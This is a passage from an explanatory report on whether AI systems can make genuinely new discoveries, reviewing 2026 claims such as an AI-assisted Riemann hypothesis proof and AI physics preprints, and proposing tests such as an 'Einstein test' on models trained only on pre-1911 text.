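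Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Newspapers also reported a 250,000-page explanation, but Alpöge had meant that figure as a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers ran it through several independent proof checkers. They also confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which guards against the kind of mix-up that made problem 124 easy.

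The certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalised version for a wider family of functions. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

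Alpöge supplied much of the direction. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* reports that he had prepared for years and says he guided the work to "the right situation", after which Claude began to leave him in awe. He credits Claude with a step involving a chain of theta lifts, a known method for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long to make the chain. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge also admits that he has only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times article in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Only Alpöge and Anthropic have seen the full record of who suggested what, so his account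 of Claude's contribution is hard to check.

Mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains new concepts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Keating's first impression is that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

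Either answer is a problem for some critics. If Tao was right, a person and a language model together created new mathematics or found a deep connection, though Alpöge may have supplied the decisive part. If he was wrong, combining existing ideas was enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, which the best mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The claim that machines can only recombine ideas would then imply little about the limits of what they can discover.

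The mathematician Alessandro Masullo may have reached the same result by a different method, without AI. His incomplete 900-page proof, which he had worked on for almost 12 years, became public hours after Alpöge's announcement. His former doctoral adviser finds it credible, but mathematicians are still checking it.

### Calculations in physics

Zahavy exempts mathematics from his claim that discovery needs bodily experience, so results in physics are more relevant to that claim. Current models are good at the mathematics that physicists use. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world-class expert almost a day. The physicists who set the problems initially marked several correct answers as wrong, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). But the problems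 tested known methods. The one problem that every model failed required finding the differential equation behind a given curve. This is closer to abduction, although the problem's ambiguous wording may also have contributed to the failures.

Three preprints from 2026 go beyond set problems. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes one about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Woit discusses another, by the physicist Nathaniel Craig, about how to define part of the standard theory of particles on a grid of points. The most ambitious is Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026).

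| Preprint | What people supplied | What the models did | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluons | A clearly stated problem that had defeated the physicists | GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours | The physicists checked the calculations by hand for a week |
| Particles on a grid | A strategy for extending a 1998 result, and several rounds of revision | Astra led the proof | Craig and colleagues proposed tests, including Lean checks, which Astra carried out |
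| Quantum gravity | The question, the physical assumptions and judgments of relevance | Astra helped with calculations and proofs | No peer review yet, and several physicists object |

The entry on what people contributed to the quantum gravity preprint is based on an October talk in which Venkatesa Chandrasekaran described how he divides work with AI. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports the talk. Chandrasekaran works at both OpenAI and Stanford, and OpenAI paid for the computing.

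Chandrasekaran's preprint addresses an old problem in physics, the infinite answers that physicists get when they apply the usual methods of quantum theory to gravity. He starts from null cones, the surfaces that light traces out as it spreads from a point or converges on one. He first solves the equations that constrain the gravitational field on these surfaces, then applies quantum rules to what remains. He gets a finite answer for a process in which two gravitons (quanta of gravity) appear and disappear, whereas the answer is infinite if he first expands in powers of the gravitational constant.

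A much simpler integral shows how this can happen. For any positive number $g$,

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dx}{x(1+gx)} = \ln\!\left(1+\frac1g\right),$$

which is finite. But if someone expands the fraction in powers of $g$ before integrating, the first term is $\int_1^\infty dx/x$, which is infinite. The infinity comes from the method of approximation.

A finite answer can still be wrong. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises the objections of one critic, who says that Chandrasekaran assumes a basic symmetry of general relativity without proving that a consistent quantum theory can have it. Chandrasekaran says he shows in an appendix that his starting theory satisfies the axioms he needs, so specialists will have to determine whether it does.

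Other reactions were harsher. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the preprint doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity, and Woit called it a publicity stunt, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said the preprint offers no testable hypotheses and overlaps with many published ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was however impressed by how much work it contains, which he thinks would once have taken years.

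Even if the mathematics holds up, the theory may not describe the real universe. The preprint recovers an accepted formula for the entropy of black holes and a known correction to it, as any good theory should, but a wrong theory might do so too. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which a theoretical physicist published a few days before the preprint, notes that physicists already have several mathematically sophisticated theories of quantum gravity and lack the experiments to choose between them. This lack of evidence holds back human theorists just as much. The preprint is therefore not yet an example of a machine discovering something about nature.

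### An enzyme and a sketchbook

Anthropic announced a biological discovery on September 23. Its system of 950 Claude agents searched genetic data for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. The company said the pattern had not been described before and resembled the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In Anthropic's laboratory, agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them.

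MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that the claim angered some biologists. One objected that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often easier than establishing what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it. Priority is also in dispute. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the pattern was unpublished but already known to some scientists, and the agents' search was at most P-creative. If the group's findings also reached the agents, the search was not P-creative either.

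A smaller case has clearer evidence. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and located a travel journal of his that a doctoral dissertation had cited. IO+ reports that Humphries then confirmed the match from the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey. This is ordinary abduction, an inference from a surprising document to the person whose authorship would explain it. It needed no new concept, but the answer was a claim about the world that Humphries could check against evidence the model had not written.

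### Asking scientists to judge ideas

Famous successes are a biased sample, because companies announce the attempts that worked. Large evaluations give a better picture of what models usually propose.

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts in language technology rated research ideas without knowing who had written them, and judged a model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recounts a 2025 follow-up in which people carried out the ideas and the model's apparent advantage disappeared. An idea can seem original simply because nobody has yet found out why it fails.

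Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger evaluation. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, removed anything that revealed its hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. Each participating author received the five most dissimilar ideas for his or her paper and rated their novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and appeal. The study received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

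To compare ideas, Bao and colleagues turned each one into a vector and measured the angle between vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(\vec a,\vec b) = \frac{\vec a\cdot\vec b}{|\vec a|\,|\vec b|}.$$

The measure is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Models that answer directly produced ideas much like one another's, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a wider range of ideas. Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether that range was narrower or wider than the range of human ideas.

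Rating ideas one at a time cannot reveal this kind of convergence. Suppose 100 scientists each ask a model for an idea and all receive the same one. If it is absent from the literature, all 100 may rate it as highly novel, even though science has gained only one new idea.

The models also seldom proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that one thing has no effect on another. Scientists don't propose them often either, but every model did so less often, including systems that could search the web. The claim in the study's summary that no model spontaneously proposes them is an overstatement. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this habit from the literature, because scientists seldom publish negative results. They expect it to last until developers add records of failed experiments and similar material to the training data. If they are right, the habit isn't a fundamental barrier,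 since better data would remove it. Users can also ask for null hypotheses directly.

The scientists were also imperfect judges. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was novel. Their ratings could therefore undervalue an idea that breaks with current thinking, which is the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe. Automatic judges did worse, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology ideas, it correctly predicted which one a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So models can learn part of scientific taste from examples, though these examples reflect the taste of today's scientists.

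They conclude that systems drawing only on published literature are "condemned to recombination". Their data don't establish this. They measured how similar the ideas were and what the authors thought of them, not whether any idea contained a new concept. The models they name also date from 2025 or earlier.

Doing research is a stricter test than proposing it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work that competes with their own. Still, the obstacle seems to have shifted from running experiments to producing research that the authors would accept.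 In an evaluation of an older system, Sakana's AI Scientist, coding errors ruined 42% of the experiments.

### Which versions of the novelty barrier survive

Language models can produce answers that people don't already have. Proof checkers have confirmed new proofs of Erdős problems and of the Riemann hypothesis, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed cases. The models are also not limited to easy problems. If Alpöge's account is accurate, a model can contribute steps beyond the expertise of the person working with it.

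These results come from models with further training and tools, so they provide little evidence about text-only predictors. Most of the successes also involved a proof checker or a person who tested the output, as one would expect from Sutton's criterion for discovery. Even if a predictor combined with a verifier proved the Riemann hypothesis, prediction alone might still be unable to discover anything.

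Claims about every possible algorithm are harder to refute. If a program proved the Riemann hypothesis, Mappouras and Rossides could say that it already contained that capability, just as they could about AlphaZero's chess. But their theorem would then be compatible with machines doing mathematics that no human had managed, and we could predict little from it about what machines will fail to do.

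The claim that machines cannot invent new representational primitives has not been refuted, because nobody has yet identified a concept in any of these proofs that mathematicians have used elsewhere. Nothing in the record shows a machine changing the rules of a field, as Kekulé did for chemistry. Zahavy's claim about new physical axioms has not been refuted either, since no observation has confirmed a theory that a model proposed. People chose nearly all the problems, so the results are no evidence against the view that general intelligence requires goals of one's own.

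But the lack of such examples is only weak evidence that machines can't produce them. Companies have mostly aimed their systems at famous open problems, where everyone agrees on what a solution would be. A system may invent a useful concept while working on such a problem, but nobody has been looking for one. Mathematicians have also had less than two weeks to study the Riemann proof.

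## How one could test for a barrier

The discoveries that AI systems have made so far are a poor test of the supposed barriers, because companies chose the problems and publicised the successes. Researchers could avoid both faults by planning a test. They would have to name the class of system that the barrier supposedly stops and state in advance which result would count against the barrier. One testable claim is that no language model will crack a nut with an object it has never encountered. The claim that no language model will *really* improvise is untestable if its author decides afterwards what counts as real improvisation.

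People should attempt the same task as the AI, with the same information, time and equipment. If they also do badly, the task may be too hard or the answer key may be wrong. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises this problem for physics. Neither AI nor people have found the next general relativity, and the era of simple theories that experiments can test may be over. The paper therefore recommends tests with known answers, set in artificial worlds with hidden laws or in the past. If AI systems passed these tests but still made no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might lie in physics itself.

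### Slow progress and a plateau

One genuine success refutes the claim that no system of some class can do a thing. One failure is compatible with almost any explanation. Suppose that people average 80% on a test and that two AI systems both score 10%. Their developers then increase the computing power tenfold, $n$ times over, and the scores follow these invented curves:

$$A(n) = 100 - 90 \times 0.8^n, \qquad B(n) = 30 - 20 \times 0.3^n.$$

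| Computing power | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 10% |
| 10× | 28% | 24% |
| 100× | 42% | 28% |
| 1,000× | 54% | 29% |
| 10,000× | 63% | 30% |
| 10,000,000× | 81% | 30% |

At the start, a critic would have equal grounds for calling either system stuck. After one increase, the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. It takes several more increases to show that A is improving slowly while B has stopped. A overtakes people after seven increases, which would take seven years at the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

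B's plateau is still evidence only about the factors its developers varied. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's force looked stuck until Liu and colleagues changed how they encoded its inputs. A plateau is much stronger evidence of a barrier when a theory predicts both its height and what would end it. For example, a critic might show that ordinary text contains the answers to only 30% of the questions, and predict that a text-only predictor will level off at 30% while a model with a camera will exceed it.

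Scores near zero can hide progress, because a model can get steadily better at each step of a long solution while its chance of completing the whole solution stays tiny. Progress may then look like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump, so researchers should score the steps as well.

### Training on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of the novelty barrier. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports his wording: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it can independently derive a breakthrough like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. The name "Einstein test" goes back at least to January 2025, when Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, asked whether an AI could reproduce a known insight, or one formally equivalent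 to it, from the data available beforehand. They proposed it as a sign of potential superintelligence, a higher standard than AGI. In their version:

1. Developers submit their system and training procedure to a committee, which checks that nothing steers the system towards an answer.
2. The committee chooses a discovery and assembles the data that existed before it.
3. The developers train the system on those data.
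4. The committee, with historians' help, poses the questions that motivated the original discoverers, without implying that an answer exists.
5. A separate team supplies experimental results on request, if people of the period could have obtained them.
6. The run ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up.

The fourth step can introduce hints. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, without the insight of relativity. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is one of the main conclusions of Einstein's theory, so including it in the question gives away part of the answer. A committee could guard against this by adding decoys, such as anomalies that turned out to have ordinary explanations, to see whether the system proposes to replace existing physics every time.

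The judges can also do part of the system's work by picking out the right idea for it. If a model writes down that idea once in 10,000 tries and the judges read 100,000 attempts, they will almost certainly find it, because they know what to look for. Einstein had to recognise the idea himself, so the system should have to choose one answer to submit.

A fair test seems to require a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date, because researchers cannot simply tell a current model to ignore the last century. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the results to the twenty-first century. In another experiment, up to a fifth of a model's answers contained remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known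 that". Further training on period texts improved the style, but expert readers still picked out the authentic passage 56% of the time, and chose the retrained model's passage 30% of the time.

Several such models now exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, released in June, which has 7.24 billion weights and a knowledge cutoff of 1913. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. To look for leaks, they took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and measured how much each description surprised the model:

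$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}.$$

The model's surprise rose around the cutoff, whereas a modern model's stayed flat. Luo and colleagues then asked the model about 1,744 of the events directly. The better-informed version gave the right year and correct details for only 6.2% of the events before 1914 and about 0.1% of those after 1913, which is roughly one event. If a model can recall so few of the events it could have read about, direct questions will probably miss most leaked events too.

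Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals catalogued under the year of their first issue. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books with an intended cutoff of 1840. His first dating program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After he rebuilt the collection, the model did assign lower probabilities to events after 1840 than to earlier ones. Yet the collection still contained at least four later books and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor, and none of his tests on the model revealed them. Such remnants hardly matter for studying historical prose, but a single page about curved space could ruin the Einstein test.

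These models are also weak. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Nobody should expect it to derive general relativity, so its failure to do so would be no evidence about novelty. A useful control would be to teach the model the theory afterwards. If it cannot follow the theory even with a textbook, it lacked the ability to understand the answer, and researchers learn little from its failure to invent the theory.

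Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, has similar problems. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens, and its answers still showed knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. It also does poorly by modern standards on questions about its own period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, it scored about 20 in one version and 23 in another, against 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This is partly due to scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by hand, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion historical tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

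There is still no clear evidence of rediscovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* names a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. Luo and colleagues evaluated TypewriterLM's knowledge and language skills, and mention the Einstein test only as a use that leaks would invalidate. Levine and colleagues tried the more modest task of teaching models trained on pre-1931 text to program in Python from a few examples. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. But the share of solved problems rose slowly and steadily with computing power, like system A's score and unlike system B's.

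A clean success would be strong evidence against Zahavy's claim that a language model cannot make Einstein's jump. Zahavy already accepts that a model might derive the theory once it has the assumptions, so he could reply that the questions had supplied them. To answer him, the committee would need a record of every prompt. A failure would leave open whether AGI is possible, because almost no human adult could pass the test either. Benrimoh and colleagues add that a model that failed with the limited data of 1905 might still make discoveries with the data available today.

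Thomas Wolf (2025) suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about yet. Researchers can then use the strongest models, and scientists who have not heard of the discovery can provide a human baseline. However, earlier papers and talks often contain much of a recent discovery, and few recent discoveries compare with relativity.

### Withholding a concept

The Einstein test covers a whole theory, but Cao and Yang's claim that AI rarely adds a new basic concept calls for a smaller test. For example, researchers could test whether a current model would form the concept of number on its own, which Cao and Yang doubt. Number is hard to remove from ordinary text because plurals and words like "both" and "again" also express it, so researchers would need to build a simulated world and train a model there from scratch.

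The researchers would then give the model tasks that never mention number but are easier with a concept of it, such as fetching a cup for every guest from another room in a single trip, or noticing in the evening that a sheep is missing. The cups and sheep should vary in size and spacing so that the model can't succeed just by judging the area they cover. If the model did well, they would test it without further training on something quite different, such as laying out one pebble for each drumbeat. Success there would suggest that the model has a concept of number rather than a method that works only for the earlier tasks.

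Next, the researchers look inside the network for a state that five guests and five drumbeats share. If changing that state makes the model fetch six cups instead of five, the model is using it. Finally, they remove the state and measure whether the model gets worse at learning later tasks, which is close to what Cao and Yang's conditions require of a useful new primitive. Nearly all adults learned to count from someone else, so a fairer human baseline would come from a game that depends on a concept for which the players have no word.

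No published experiment seems to have done all this, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried a less demanding method in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They used unlearning, further training meant to suppress particular knowledge, to make models forget well-known algorithms, and then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and the algorithms they did recover tended to have a simple structure or main idea. Preventing the models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, also lowered the recovery rate sharply, which suggests that they had relied on memory.

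Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the answer. But unlearning may also damage related knowledge that an inventor would need, which would lower the rate. Without a measure of both effects, the result could be too high or too low. Testing the models on unrelated problems of similar difficulty would help show how much damage the unlearning had done.

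In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove technical terms instead of knowledge, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles to see whether a model can reconstruct the solution. But a model may still recognise the puzzle, and whoever wrote it knew which details mattered. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) avoids the second problem by giving an AI agent a simulator or a dataset. In one of its seven tests, the agent has to infer Maxwell's equations from a simulation of electricity and magnetism without prior knowledge of calculus. That condition rules out every current language model, since all of them were trained on text about calculus.

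If a model formed a concept of number, Cao and Yang would have to give up their prediction about number. They could still point out that the researchers chose tasks in which number was useful, and that a scientist often has to find such tasks first. Mappouras and Rossides could say that the training procedure already contained the concept, but this objection would be informative only if they had named it beforehand.

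### Unfamiliar objects

Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can find a new use for an object, such as the engine block in their example, only by luck. Testing this requires objects that no text describes. Researchers could make a set of odd tools after the model's knowledge cutoff, some springy, some sticky when warm, some heavier at one end, and give a robot a goal such as getting a ball out of a narrow tube. Nobody would list the tools' uses. People would attempt the same task through the same cameras and robot arms, so that researchers don't mistake the limits of a clumsy gripper for a failure to think of a new use.

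The researchers can measure how often luck alone would succeed. If random actions get the ball out once in 400 attempts on average, and the robot regularly needs about six, chance is a poor explanation for its success. The researchers should also count how many attempts the people need, since Roli and colleagues accept that human insight often involves trial and error.

A simulation would be cheaper and would allow thousands of runs, but Roli and colleagues could dismiss a success there as they dismiss Avida's. If the robot succeeded with real objects, they could still deny that it had discovered anything new, but they would have to give up the prediction that it must fail.

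### Models with and without senses

Critics of text-only training often expect it to leave gaps in physical understanding. Comparing existing products cannot isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its use of them. A better experiment would train three models of the same design on the same text. The first would receive nothing else, the second would also receive video, touch and movement recordings from robots, and the third would receive written descriptions of those recordings. Researchers would repeat this at several model sizes, then give the models new physical problems in words, whose answers they have established by experiment. They might ask whether a half-full bag of rice will stay upright on a tilted tray lined with wet cloth.

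If the second model's lead over the first shrinks as the models grow, sensory input reduces the amount of training data needed, but text can eventually make up for its absence. If the lead persists and the third model shares it, words can carry the missing information, but people don't usually write it down. If the lead persists and the third model does no better than the first, that would be the best evidence so far for a barrier to learning about the physical world from text.

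Even a comparison between matched models can mislead if the questions favour one model. Levine and colleagues trained a modern version of talkie on text from the web, using the same design and computing power. It did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead in knowledge disappeared when they left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Similarly, in the sensory experiment, a question such as "what colour is this tray?" would only show that one model had seen the tray.

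A tie between the three models would count against Bender and Koller's inference that a system lacking meaning would give bad advice about bears, but not against their claim about meaning itself. Harnad could accept a tie, because his theory no longer gives much reason to expect failure at written tasks. Zahavy could object that predicting what a bag of rice will do is very different from finding a new axiom.

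### Puzzles without instructions

Jaeger says that an agent in a large world has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests a small part of this ability. Its interactive puzzles come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation reported that people could solve all the puzzles, while the best of the leading models at the time scored 0.5%.

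That might have looked like a barrier until the foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness passes on what happens in the puzzle, turns the model's output into moves, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, while the 99.9% came from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to a model at any moment. A long puzzle produces a lot of this material, so better handling of it may well explain the higher score.

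The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5. When testing for a barrier, the higher score matters more, as long as the harness contains no solutions, because a limit that better software around the model can remove is an engineering problem. A critic would also have to say whether "Astra" means the network alone or the network with its memory tools.

The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Jaeger could correctly reply that every puzzle is still a small world, with a limited set of moves and a goal that its designer chose. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is thus no evidence that a system can choose its own goals, but it does count against the broader claim that an algorithm cannot get started unless someone has first told it what the problem is.

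### Unexplained outputs and an invented word

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test of creativity named after Ada Lovelace. To pass, a machine must produce an output that its designers cannot explain how it produced, even with full knowledge of the machine and time to study it. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out a hardware accident. The test was meant to meet Lovelace's objection to the Analytical Engine.

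The test doesn't make clear what counts as an explanation. Developers can reproduce every multiplication that leads a language model to its next token. If that is enough, no program can ever pass, not even one that founds a new branch of mathematics, and the test rules out creative programs by definition. If an explanation must be something a person can follow, developers cannot yet give one for most of what a large network writes, so even a routine thank-you letter would pass. On this second reading, a proof would also stop being creative once somebody worked out how the network had found it. Yet nobody would think less of Kekulé's idea for the ring structure of benzene if neuroscientists explained how he came to imagine it.

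A June 2025 questionnaire has the opposite fault, because any system that writes well would find it hard to fail. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, told 13 language models about an unknown object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft, elastic and absorbs light. The models had to invent a story about it, say what its feelings would be like, and relate its warmth to its absorption of light. Each model answered five times and could earn up to 60 points for qualities such as originality, coherence and style. Several commercial models scored consistently high, and Oka suggests they may be acquiring the capacities that the grounding problem requires.

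But the description consists of familiar words, and a model can write about a warm, soft thing by using what texts say about warm, soft things. Harnad's question is whether those familiar words mean anything to the model, and the questionnaire is built on the assumption that they do. Klubens also don't exist, so the answers can't be checked against a real one. A better version would follow Piantadosi and Hill's test for the octopus by putting a real object with an invented name among similar ones and having the system pick it out.

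### What behaviour cannot settle

Some proposed barriers would not affect what a system does, so these tests cannot detect them. If Masi is right that words can mean something only to a conscious system, a machine without experience could still pass every test described here. The tests cannot settle Searle's claim about understanding either, because he designed the Chinese Room to give perfect answers.

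Other claims can be tested with a different kind of evidence. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, reference depends on a word's history, so researchers would have to study where a system's use of the word came from. Whether a machine has its own goals in Jaeger's sense depends on whether its processes produce and maintain one another. An engineer could establish this by examining how the machine works, regardless of any statements it produces about its goals.

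If a claim that no algorithm can do something specifies the task, a single program that performs the task refutes it. Failed attempts cannot confirm the claim, however many there are, because there are always programs that nobody has tried, and only a proof could cover those.
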